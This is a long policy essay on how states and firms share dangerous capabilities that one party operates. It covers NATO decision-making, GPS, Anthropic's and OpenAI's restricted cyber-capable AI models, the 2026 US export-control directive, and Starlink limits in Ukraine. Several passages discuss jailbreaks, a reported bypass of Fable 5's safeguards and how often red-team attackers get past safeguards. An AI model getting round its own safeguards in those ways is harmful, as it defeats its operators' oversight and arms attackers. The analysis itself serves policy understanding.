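# Sharing a dangerous AI capability among states and firms when one party operates it

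## What sharing under one operator means

Many states and companies depend on technology that somebody else runs. The United States operates the GPS satellites that ships, aircraft and phones worldwide use to find their position. Since 2026, governments, banks and software makers have used a few American AI models, run on servers that American companies control, to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems. Such dependence is ordinary while everyone agrees on how the technology is used. It becomes harder when the technology is a dangerous capability, one whose misuse or failure could cause mass harm, and the parties disagree about how far its use may go.

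In a hypothetical case, states A, B and C pay for a system that breaks into computer networks and disables them. State D runs it from its own territory. C also lends D some technicians and hosts a relay station that carries the system's traffic. D now wants to shut down an enemy's power grid, but C objects because the grid also powers hospitals.

D is the *operator*, the party that physically runs the capability and can switch it on or off. A company or a joint body can also be an operator. A, B and C are *partners*. Each one pays for, hosts, staffs, uses or depends on the system without running it. If a company ran the system for D, the company would be the operator and D would be its *home state*, the state whose law binds it. A home state can overrule its operator. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, switched off its two most advanced models for every customer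 after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disagreed with the order.

C's position that the system must not touch power grids is an *escalation limit*, which is an agreed or claimed bound on how far, against whom or for what purpose the operator may use the capability. The definition includes claimed bounds because A and B may never have agreed to C's limit, and D may deny that it exists.

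If C has only a right of *consultation*, D must listen to C before deciding but can then go ahead. A *veto* is the power to stop the decision. C might hold one on paper, as a vote, or in practice, because it can close the relay station, though the practical veto lasts only until D finds another route for the traffic. C might instead let the operation proceed but impose a *caveat*, a restriction on what a partner's own people, equipment or territory may do. For example, it could bar its technicians from working on the grid attack. If D cannot replace them, the caveat works as a veto. The four states could also have made C's consent necessary by installing a *release lock*, a technical device that keeps the capability from working until the required parties have agreed.

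### How NATO decides

Several of the older cases come from NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American states. Its highest political body, the North Atlantic Council, has a representative from each member and takes no votes. Members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all (NATO, 2023). Often the secretary general circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless a member objects in writing. Michel (2024), in *FOI Memo 8507*, argues that this "silence procedure" matters a great deal in practice, because a doubtful government can let a decision pass without saying yes. Once the council has approved an operation, one officer, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, is responsible for carrying it out with forces borrowed from members. NATO's *Troop contributions* (2025) explains that the alliance owns some specialised equipment but has no troops of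 its own, and that member governments decide what to lend and with what restrictions. Even the United States transfers no forces until the commander requests them for a particular operation, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016).

Every NATO member can formally veto the alliance's decisions and place caveats on the use of its own soldiers, but both powers are weaker in practice than they look. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, Turkey asked the council to authorise planning for its defence, and France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days, Belgium and Germany agreed to move the request to a committee on which France had no seat, and the committee quickly approved it. Caveats had more effect in Afghanistan. *NATO at War* (2014) lists them, along with shortages of troops and equipment, among the reasons why insurgents came under less pressure and the United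 States had to send many more soldiers. Michel gives a milder account, in which the number and use of caveats fell after commanders applied pressure in public and in private. He also points out that governments made critical decisions about the war outside NATO, especially in Washington, where no other ally had a veto.

### Output, decision and possession

"Sharing" a capability can mean three things that are often confused. A partner may share the *output*, which means it receives what the system produces, such as a position fix, an intelligence report or a list of software flaws. It may share the *decision* to use the system, through consultation or a veto. Or it may share *possession*, which means it holds a working copy that it can run itself. In the invented case, D could send A all the intelligence the system gathers without ever asking A's opinion. D could give C a vote on every target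 but none of the code. D could also give B a complete copy, after which neither would need the other's permission to run the system.

With GPS, other countries receive the output and nothing else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal for years, and that after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia then spent tens of billions of dollars between them to build Galileo, build BeiDou and restore the older GLONASS, respectively. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even friends will duplicate a capability that the whole world depends on and one state controls, because assurances are never fully credible. That seems right for powers that can afford it, but most countries that use GPS have built no system of their own and have lived with output alone.

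A partner can also share in decisions about a capability without possessing it. NATO describes its nuclear arrangements this way, as shared political responsibility and decision-making that "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons". Conversely, anyone who downloads a published AI model can run their copy as they like but has no influence over what the developer builds next. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, already separated developing frontier AI, distributing access to it and controlling its inputs into distinct functions that different institutions might take on.

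### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write, program, analyse and operate a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers make one. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network gets something wrong. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

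Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. They are extremely expensive to create but cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them and sell *hosted access*, in which the model runs on a server that receives the user's requests and sends back only the answers. In the terms above, hosted access is output. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building an AI search system from fully open parts, notes that customers of hosted access are exposed to changes in price, terms of service, permitted uses, and whether access continues at all. The operator can make these changes without anyone's cooperation because it handles every request. It may also be able to read the requests. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow two terms from the political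 scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for what a state gains from being at the hub of a network. It can cut others off (the chokepoint effect), and it can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). An AI company that hosts its own model has both powers over its customers, and its home state may be able to use them through the company.

A partner that wants more than this can run a downloaded or licensed model on domestic servers instead of training its own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. No foreign government can switch off such a copy, but it becomes outdated and is useless without the machines to run it.

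*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring by which an AI operator restricts what users can do with a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models often combine several kinds. They train the model to behave in certain ways, run classifiers (programs that screen content for dangerous material), and enforce rules of acceptable use. They combine them because each one lets some attacks through. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* described in November 2025, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", the tricks that get round safeguards. It says it tries to make them narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest by monitoring, and for one of its models it began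 keeping customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring. A foreign ministry that uses such a model to test its own defences therefore gives the operator a record of their weaknesses.

The operator of a hosted model also uses safeguards to set the escalation limit, and it can set a different limit for each customer. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic updated *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page on its programme for sharing cyber capability with defenders, to announce three tiers of access with reduced blocking classifiers for security professionals who qualify. Handing over the weights would end this arrangement, because whoever holds them can train the safeguards out. Losing its limits is a respectable reason for an operator to refuse to hand over the weights, as well as a convenient one.

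### Why cyber capability came first

Cybersecurity is the first field in which AI developers have shared a dangerous capability with chosen partners on these terms, because defenders and attackers need the same skill. Both search for the many unnoticed flaws in software. A defender who finds one reports it so that the software's maintainers can repair it, while an attacker keeps it secret and writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in or do damage. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic began sharing in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Anyone able to connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash it remotely. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it, but someone else with the same model could have kept the flaw secret.

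Releasing such a model to everyone arms attackers, while locking it away leaves the flaws in place until another model finds them. Anthropic gave hosted access to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain critical software, and OpenAI made its own limited release soon after. Developers have so far handled biological risk differently. When they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, several released the models to the public with additional safeguards. Demand probably explains the difference, since every bank, hospital and ministry has software to defend and very few have a defensive use for knowledge about pathogens. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that by early June a small circle had access to the cyber models, and that there was concern that most other governments and central banks would come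 to depend on American firms for their security.

On cyber tasks in mid-2026, a state gave up a good deal of capability by relying on a model that it could possess. Much of the alarm about such capabilities began with the developers, who have capital to raise, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of their announcements belong under "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". Government testing is better evidence, and they cite a joint British and American assessment of July 2026. One test used a simulated corporate network of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours to complete. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights, did so once in ten. Another test set 41 tasks in exploiting recent flaws. The best closed models achieved the most severe outcome, running code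 of their own choosing, on about twenty of these tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models.

Woodward and Rogoyski also caution against urgency, because basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords still account for most successful intrusions, and AI does not yet break into well-maintained networks. They expect the exposure to grow as the models improve. The problem will probably also spread beyond cyber security. Anthropic predicts in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other capabilities will strengthen both attackers and defenders.

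### Five questions

Arrangements for sharing a nuclear bomb, a uranium plant and an AI model can be compared by asking the same five questions about each, even though the objects themselves have little in common.

1. Who owns it? Paying for a system does not always make a partner an owner, and an owner may have no hand on the controls.
2. Who runs it? This means the people who can physically start and stop the capability, and the state whose law they must obey.
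3. Who decides on use? Somebody sets the limits in advance, and somebody, perhaps not the same party, judges on the day whether a particular use falls inside them.
4. What can an objector do? It may be able to speak, vote, withhold something, keep its own people out, or only complain afterwards.
5. What happens when a partner leaves or is cut off? It may keep a working copy, some trained staff, a refund or nothing, and the operator may or may not be able to carry on without it.

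## Access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview, with roughly 50 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The partners used the model to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic says that by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

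On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were in the new group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

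Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government already influenced the choice. *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations for approval and then added 50 more. (Anthropic announced 50 and 150, so the two counts probably cover different things.) One of the new partners was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Shortly after the expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, and the company complied at once, according to Tom's Hardware, which draws on reporting by Wired. Nobody had yet threatened export controls, so the White House could evidently veto a foreign partner just by asking. SK Telecom employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but other companies in its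 parent group have extensive Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. Korea's three big carriers denied any link to the export controls that followed.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, whether inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

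Export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross borders. They fit a hosted model badly because its weights never leave the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that access to a capability crosses the border instead. The directive reached foreign users inside the United States by relying on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil counts as exporting it. Reddie thinks it debatable whether existing law clearly supports treating the use of a hosted model this way. He also remarks that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose for Anthropic, presumably because American customers also lost access.

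The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Four House members, two from each party, set out the apparent legal basis in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office. The rule they identified concerns the risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use the exported item. They asked what evidence the department had of such a risk and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked who would decide when access could return, and by what criteria. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

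The government gave no official explanation for most of a week, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. According to the account that later emerged, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same and use the model for cyber attacks, and they named Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies among the potential users. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part. The Washington Post's White House sources said that the administration had already been considering export controls for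 several weeks. If so, Amazon's report affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself.

Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that several less capable models could find the flaws Amazon reported. It also said that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its flagship product with its own tests, weeks after it had filed to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That finding would not settle whether the government was right to worry about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was covered by the same order.

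Anthropic objected more strongly to the process. It said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute, through a transparent and fair procedure, and on the basis of technical facts. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release a new one, since nobody knows how to make a model that resists every bypass.

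Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown the US government had ordered, according to GovCon Wire, citing the news site Nextgov/FCW. Anthropic said the directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. The American firms Dragos and Cisco still had the preview a week later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

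She also reported that ENISA had been cut off, though the agency may have been on the list of partners without using Mythos much, or at all. The directive came less than two weeks after the new partners were announced, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* paraphrases an EU spokesman as still referring, on 1 July, to discussions "to gain access" to the model.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown led the talks with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said this reduced friction. The company was already feuding with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could regain access to Mythos 5. His letter, quoted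 in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, waived the licence for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees.

The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French engineer at an American bank on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, while the French government's cyber agency could not. Concern about foreign nationals as such does not easily explain this difference. It makes more sense if the government trusted American organisations to supervise whoever worked for them.

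The department lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Under the terms in Lutnick's letter, described in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic fell short of its commitments. The first condition lets the department act even if Anthropic has done everything it promised.

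Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised designated US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff available during testing. It also promised to tell the US government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to set aside computing power for government research. It made no matching promise to notify foreign partners, whose own networks a bypass might endanger, but said it hoped the collaboration would offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination.

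The government could restrict access without a formal order. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI complied with the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the model's first "trusted partners". Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the framework. A voluntary scheme backed by such powers lets the home state help choose partners from the start.

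Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Bove calls the result a "fragile truce" and notes that the risk of another shutdown would remain a concern for Anthropic's planned share sale. That risk gives the company a reason to settle the next disagreement in private, which would make partners even less likely to learn what their access depended on.

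### Allies and the Ankara summit

European lawmakers called Washington's ability to stop access a "kill switch" and said that it strengthened the case for AI systems under European control. The State of AI reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, made a more specific complaint. He asked for consultation, though not a veto, telling Axios that strategic partners should take part in the process so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

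Allies had little success turning these complaints into a negotiation. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs to AI, while Washington was still restricting their access to the models. An EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a future technology dialogue, which was expected to cover frontier models and cybersecurity. EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said European legislation was not up for negotiation.

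NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Politico reported before the summit that allies were frustrated by the changes of course and were demanding access, according to The Next Web's summary, *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and predicted informal conversations instead. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone because it was being reorganised. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she was going partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models.

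NATO's consensus rule did not help the allies here, because the Commerce Department's decision never came before the council. A dissatisfied ally could only have blocked other NATO business, and doing so would have harmed its own interests.

Allies were still seeking access late in the year. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that after the November midterm elections Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said Australia should have priority access to the best American AI tools. She also said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Her appeal suggests that even these closest allies had no right to access, or to notice before losing it. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors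 suggested that the United States build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, including Australia. Servers in Australia would bring the model under a second government's law, though Anthropic would still run it.

### Access since the summer

Foreign access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly than American access. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend the model to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came 90 days after the directive and 72 days after its withdrawal. Few dates for other foreign partners are public.

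Anthropic had meanwhile started to share the model's output without letting customers prompt it directly. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced that its Claude Security product would run Mythos 5 over a business customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot give the model other instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This lets the operator serve many more defenders at lower risk, but customers can do only what the product's designer foresaw.

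Security professionals who need to direct the model themselves can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers date from 6 October. The main terms, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are these:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
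| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government", which is one reason it sets no target time for a decision. Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems in question and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. A European grid operator that wanted to use the model at full strength against its own network would therefore have to describe that work to an American company, and perhaps to American officials. Anthropic does not say how much of an application the government sees, or whether the government can refuse one. Most defensive work does not raise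 this issue, since Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

Every tier of the programme forbids, among other things, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and interference in elections. By default, an organisation may work only on its own systems. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic therefore both writes the rules and judges whether a partner has broken them, based on usage records that the programme normally requires customers to let the company keep.

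Business customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and an early version of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets them keep those records on their own servers. UA.News' *Anthropic lets businesses store AI data on own servers*, drawing on Engadget, reports that automated checks look for signs of attacks and that Anthropic receives an alert without the underlying data. If the system works as described, a ministry could use the model without giving the operator a record of the ministry's weaknesses, though it would still depend on the operator to keep the model running.

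OpenAI has supplied many of the same European institutions. Its cyber programme, Daybreak, gives vetted defenders access to its models for work such as reviewing software and testing repairs. The EU said on 1 July that it had GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, and ENISA had received the newer GPT-6 Astra by the time Mythos 5 arrived. OpenAI also lists as users the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, as well as Ukraine's digital ministry, which uses Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure.

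The largest figure is for NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks and has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI's models. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, and the count includes both what the agency sends and what it receives. Volume alone is weak evidence of results, but OpenAI offers better evidence from other organizations. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's CERT Polska found six in the operating system of MikroTik, a maker of network routers. The manufacturers or maintainers have fixed all ten. In a joint review of 27 software projects by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' own response team, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws that they assessed. The reviewers used several frontier models, so that result can't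 be credited to OpenAI's models alone.

NATO's agency is treating the model as a product it could buy elsewhere. Its general manager said it would study its token use and costs to compare competing products, according to UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO access to AI models for cyber defense*. The option to switch gives the agency some leverage over OpenAI's prices and terms, but less protection against the US government, which had restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in the same month.

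### The five questions

Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, and their partners are customers or invited users with no ownership share in them. The two companies also run the models, sometimes on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All five companies are American, so every party that can switch a model off is subject to American law.

The company and the government decide how the models are used, and the partners have almost no say. The company sets the general limits for each tier, and its classifiers apply them to each request. The government has influenced who may use the models, first by request, then by directive, and now through the review of the top tier. In the previous section's invented case, a partner tried to restrict what the operator did with a shared weapon. With the cyber models, the limits mostly bind the partners instead. American agencies, including the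 NSA, have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence, according to The Next Web's summary of Politico. A European agency that uses the model to protect its networks has no recognised say in whether those networks become a target.

An objector can protest, negotiate or change supplier. Anthropic could do little more on 12 June, when it complied within hours and argued afterwards. A traditional partner, such as a state that hosts a base, can withhold something the operator needs. Glasswing partners supply little that Anthropic needs apart from money and bug reports, and Anthropic can do without any single partner.

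A partner that loses access has no copy of the model, but it keeps what it has learned, and flaws it repaired before the cutoff stay repaired. With GPS, by contrast, the last position fix is useless within minutes. Partners cut off on 12 June could also keep using Anthropic's older public models, which the directive did not affect. The loss grows over time as programmers write new code and attackers acquire better tools.

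### Access without a say

The European complaint was, in effect, that partners had access but no say. This was true of foreign partners in June. The directive took effect the evening it arrived, so Anthropic could not have warned them, and the government's procedure gave them no role. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department, which is responsible for relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed part in the decision.

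Some American partners had a lot of influence. Amazon belongs to Glasswing, and its researchers' report helped cause the shutdown of a model that other partners relied on. Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores four things: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If governments adopt such a scale, the companies that wrote it will have influenced when access stops. Anthropic has invited other industry partners to join the work but has offered foreign governments no particular role.

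Foreign partners have some bargaining power as customers. The EU kept negotiating and eventually obtained Mythos 5, and it had OpenAI's models in the meantime. But customers can use this power only after a decision has been made, and it works best for large buyers. SK Telecom, a big company in an allied country, appears to have lost its access within days of gaining it.

The usual reply is that a home state must be able to act fast, and this argument is fairly strong when the capability is a hosted model. Anthropic had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people, and a serious bypass could spread among them in hours. Consulting more than 15 governments would take longer, and telling them about the bypass would increase the number of people who might leak it. The operator can also restore a hosted model as quickly as it withdrew it, so a mistaken suspension does less lasting harm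 than many other emergency measures. Kessler made a related argument when lawmakers pressed him to write rules in advance, saying he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

The events of June support that reply only in part. If the administration had been considering controls for weeks, it had time to hear the company and at least a few close allies before it acted. The order was also broad partly because it was issued so quickly. A directive that allowed a few days to separate users by nationality, or that let vetted defenders keep their access, might have met the same concern without taking Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA. The government may have had secret evidence that ruled out such a directive, but it has not said so publicly, and 14 days later it found "appropriate safeguards" for the organisations on its list.

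The need for speed also does not explain how access was restored. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. If that forecast was right, the 90 days before ENISA received Mythos 5 were between a quarter and a half of the time defenders had to prepare. OpenAI's models filled some of the gap, and Anthropic's security checks may explain some of the delay. But the US government had withdrawn its emergency order 72 days before ENISA received the model, which left time to consult the allies.

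## Companies that limit military use: Starlink in Ukraine and Claude at the Pentagon

In June 2026 a government overruled a company that ran a powerful AI model. In two other disputes, companies restricted how armed forces could use their products. SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk, limited where Ukraine's army could use its Starlink internet service. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision.

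Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, which connect to terminals about the size of a folded newspaper, according to The Indian Express' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* Russia destroyed many of Ukraine's ground networks after its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian units came to depend on Starlink to share information and guide drones. SpaceX can use geofencing to switch the service on or off in specific areas.

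### Who paid, and what happened near Crimea

In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over paying for Ukraine's Starlink service. CNN published the company's figures a month later. Governments (chiefly Poland and the United States) and other donors had paid some or all of the price of about 85% of the roughly 20,000 terminals in Ukraine, but only about 30% of the cost of connecting them. SpaceX expected the next 12 months to cost almost $400 million. Musk withdrew the request soon after it became public. Paying for terminals had not given the donors a say in where they worked, while SpaceX had some claim to a say because, by its own figures, it was paying most of the running cost.

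That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast because he feared the attack would lead to nuclear war.

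Musk disputed this when The Washington Post published an excerpt. He said that SpaceX had never activated the service around Crimea and so had nothing to turn off. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction and explained that he had mistaken the date of the policy, which Musk had set earlier and only reaffirmed that night. The Post corrected its excerpt.

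On the corrected account, Musk declined to support a new attack rather than cutting off drones on their way to a target, which is easier to defend. But Ukraine's planners were no better off, because by Isaacson's account they learned of the limit only during the operation. Musk also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch the service on. If so, Washington could have lifted the limit, and Musk was not solely responsible for it.

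Later events did not bear out Musk's forecast of a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones in October 2022 and struck Russia's Black Sea Fleet many times afterwards, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The risk in September may still have been real, but a satellite company was poorly placed to estimate it.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk did order a shutdown elsewhere. Its sources said that in late September 2022 he told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, in southern Ukraine, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory. At least 100 terminals lost service. Surveillance drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops stalled, though Ukraine later recaptured the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. People still confuse the two episodes. In a November 2026 letter to Musk,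 Democratic senators on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) cited the Reuters article for a sentence about restrictions near Crimea, although the article was mainly about Kherson.

In June 2023, the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine but kept the terms secret. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. The tens of thousands of other terminals stayed under SpaceX's rules. In September, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available if it was going to rely on them in operations.

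### The Starshield slowdown of 2026

Events in October 2026 reopened the question of who controlled the most sensitive part of the service, which the contract should have settled. They concerned Starshield, SpaceX's product for governments and armed forces. Hindustan Times' *Starshield, the SpaceX satellite service Ukraine's drones rely on* explains that the name covers both a more secure communications service that runs over SpaceX's own Starlink satellites and a separate network of satellites that the US government owns. Ukraine uses the communications service, which the US government buys from SpaceX.

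In mid-October Starshield terminals stopped working on fast-moving objects. They soon worked again, but only at speeds of up to about 160 kilometres an hour, which was too slow for Ukraine's interceptor drones to catch some Russian attack drones. The disruption lasted until 24 October, according to the senators, and Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that time. The speed cap was a crude way to limit escalation because it hampered the defence of Ukrainian cities as well as Ukrainian strikes in occupied territory.

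American officials and Musk disagreed about who had imposed the slowdown. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. If the White House gave the order, it was probably using the service as leverage, since the slowdown affected drones over Ukraine and the refineries were in Russia.

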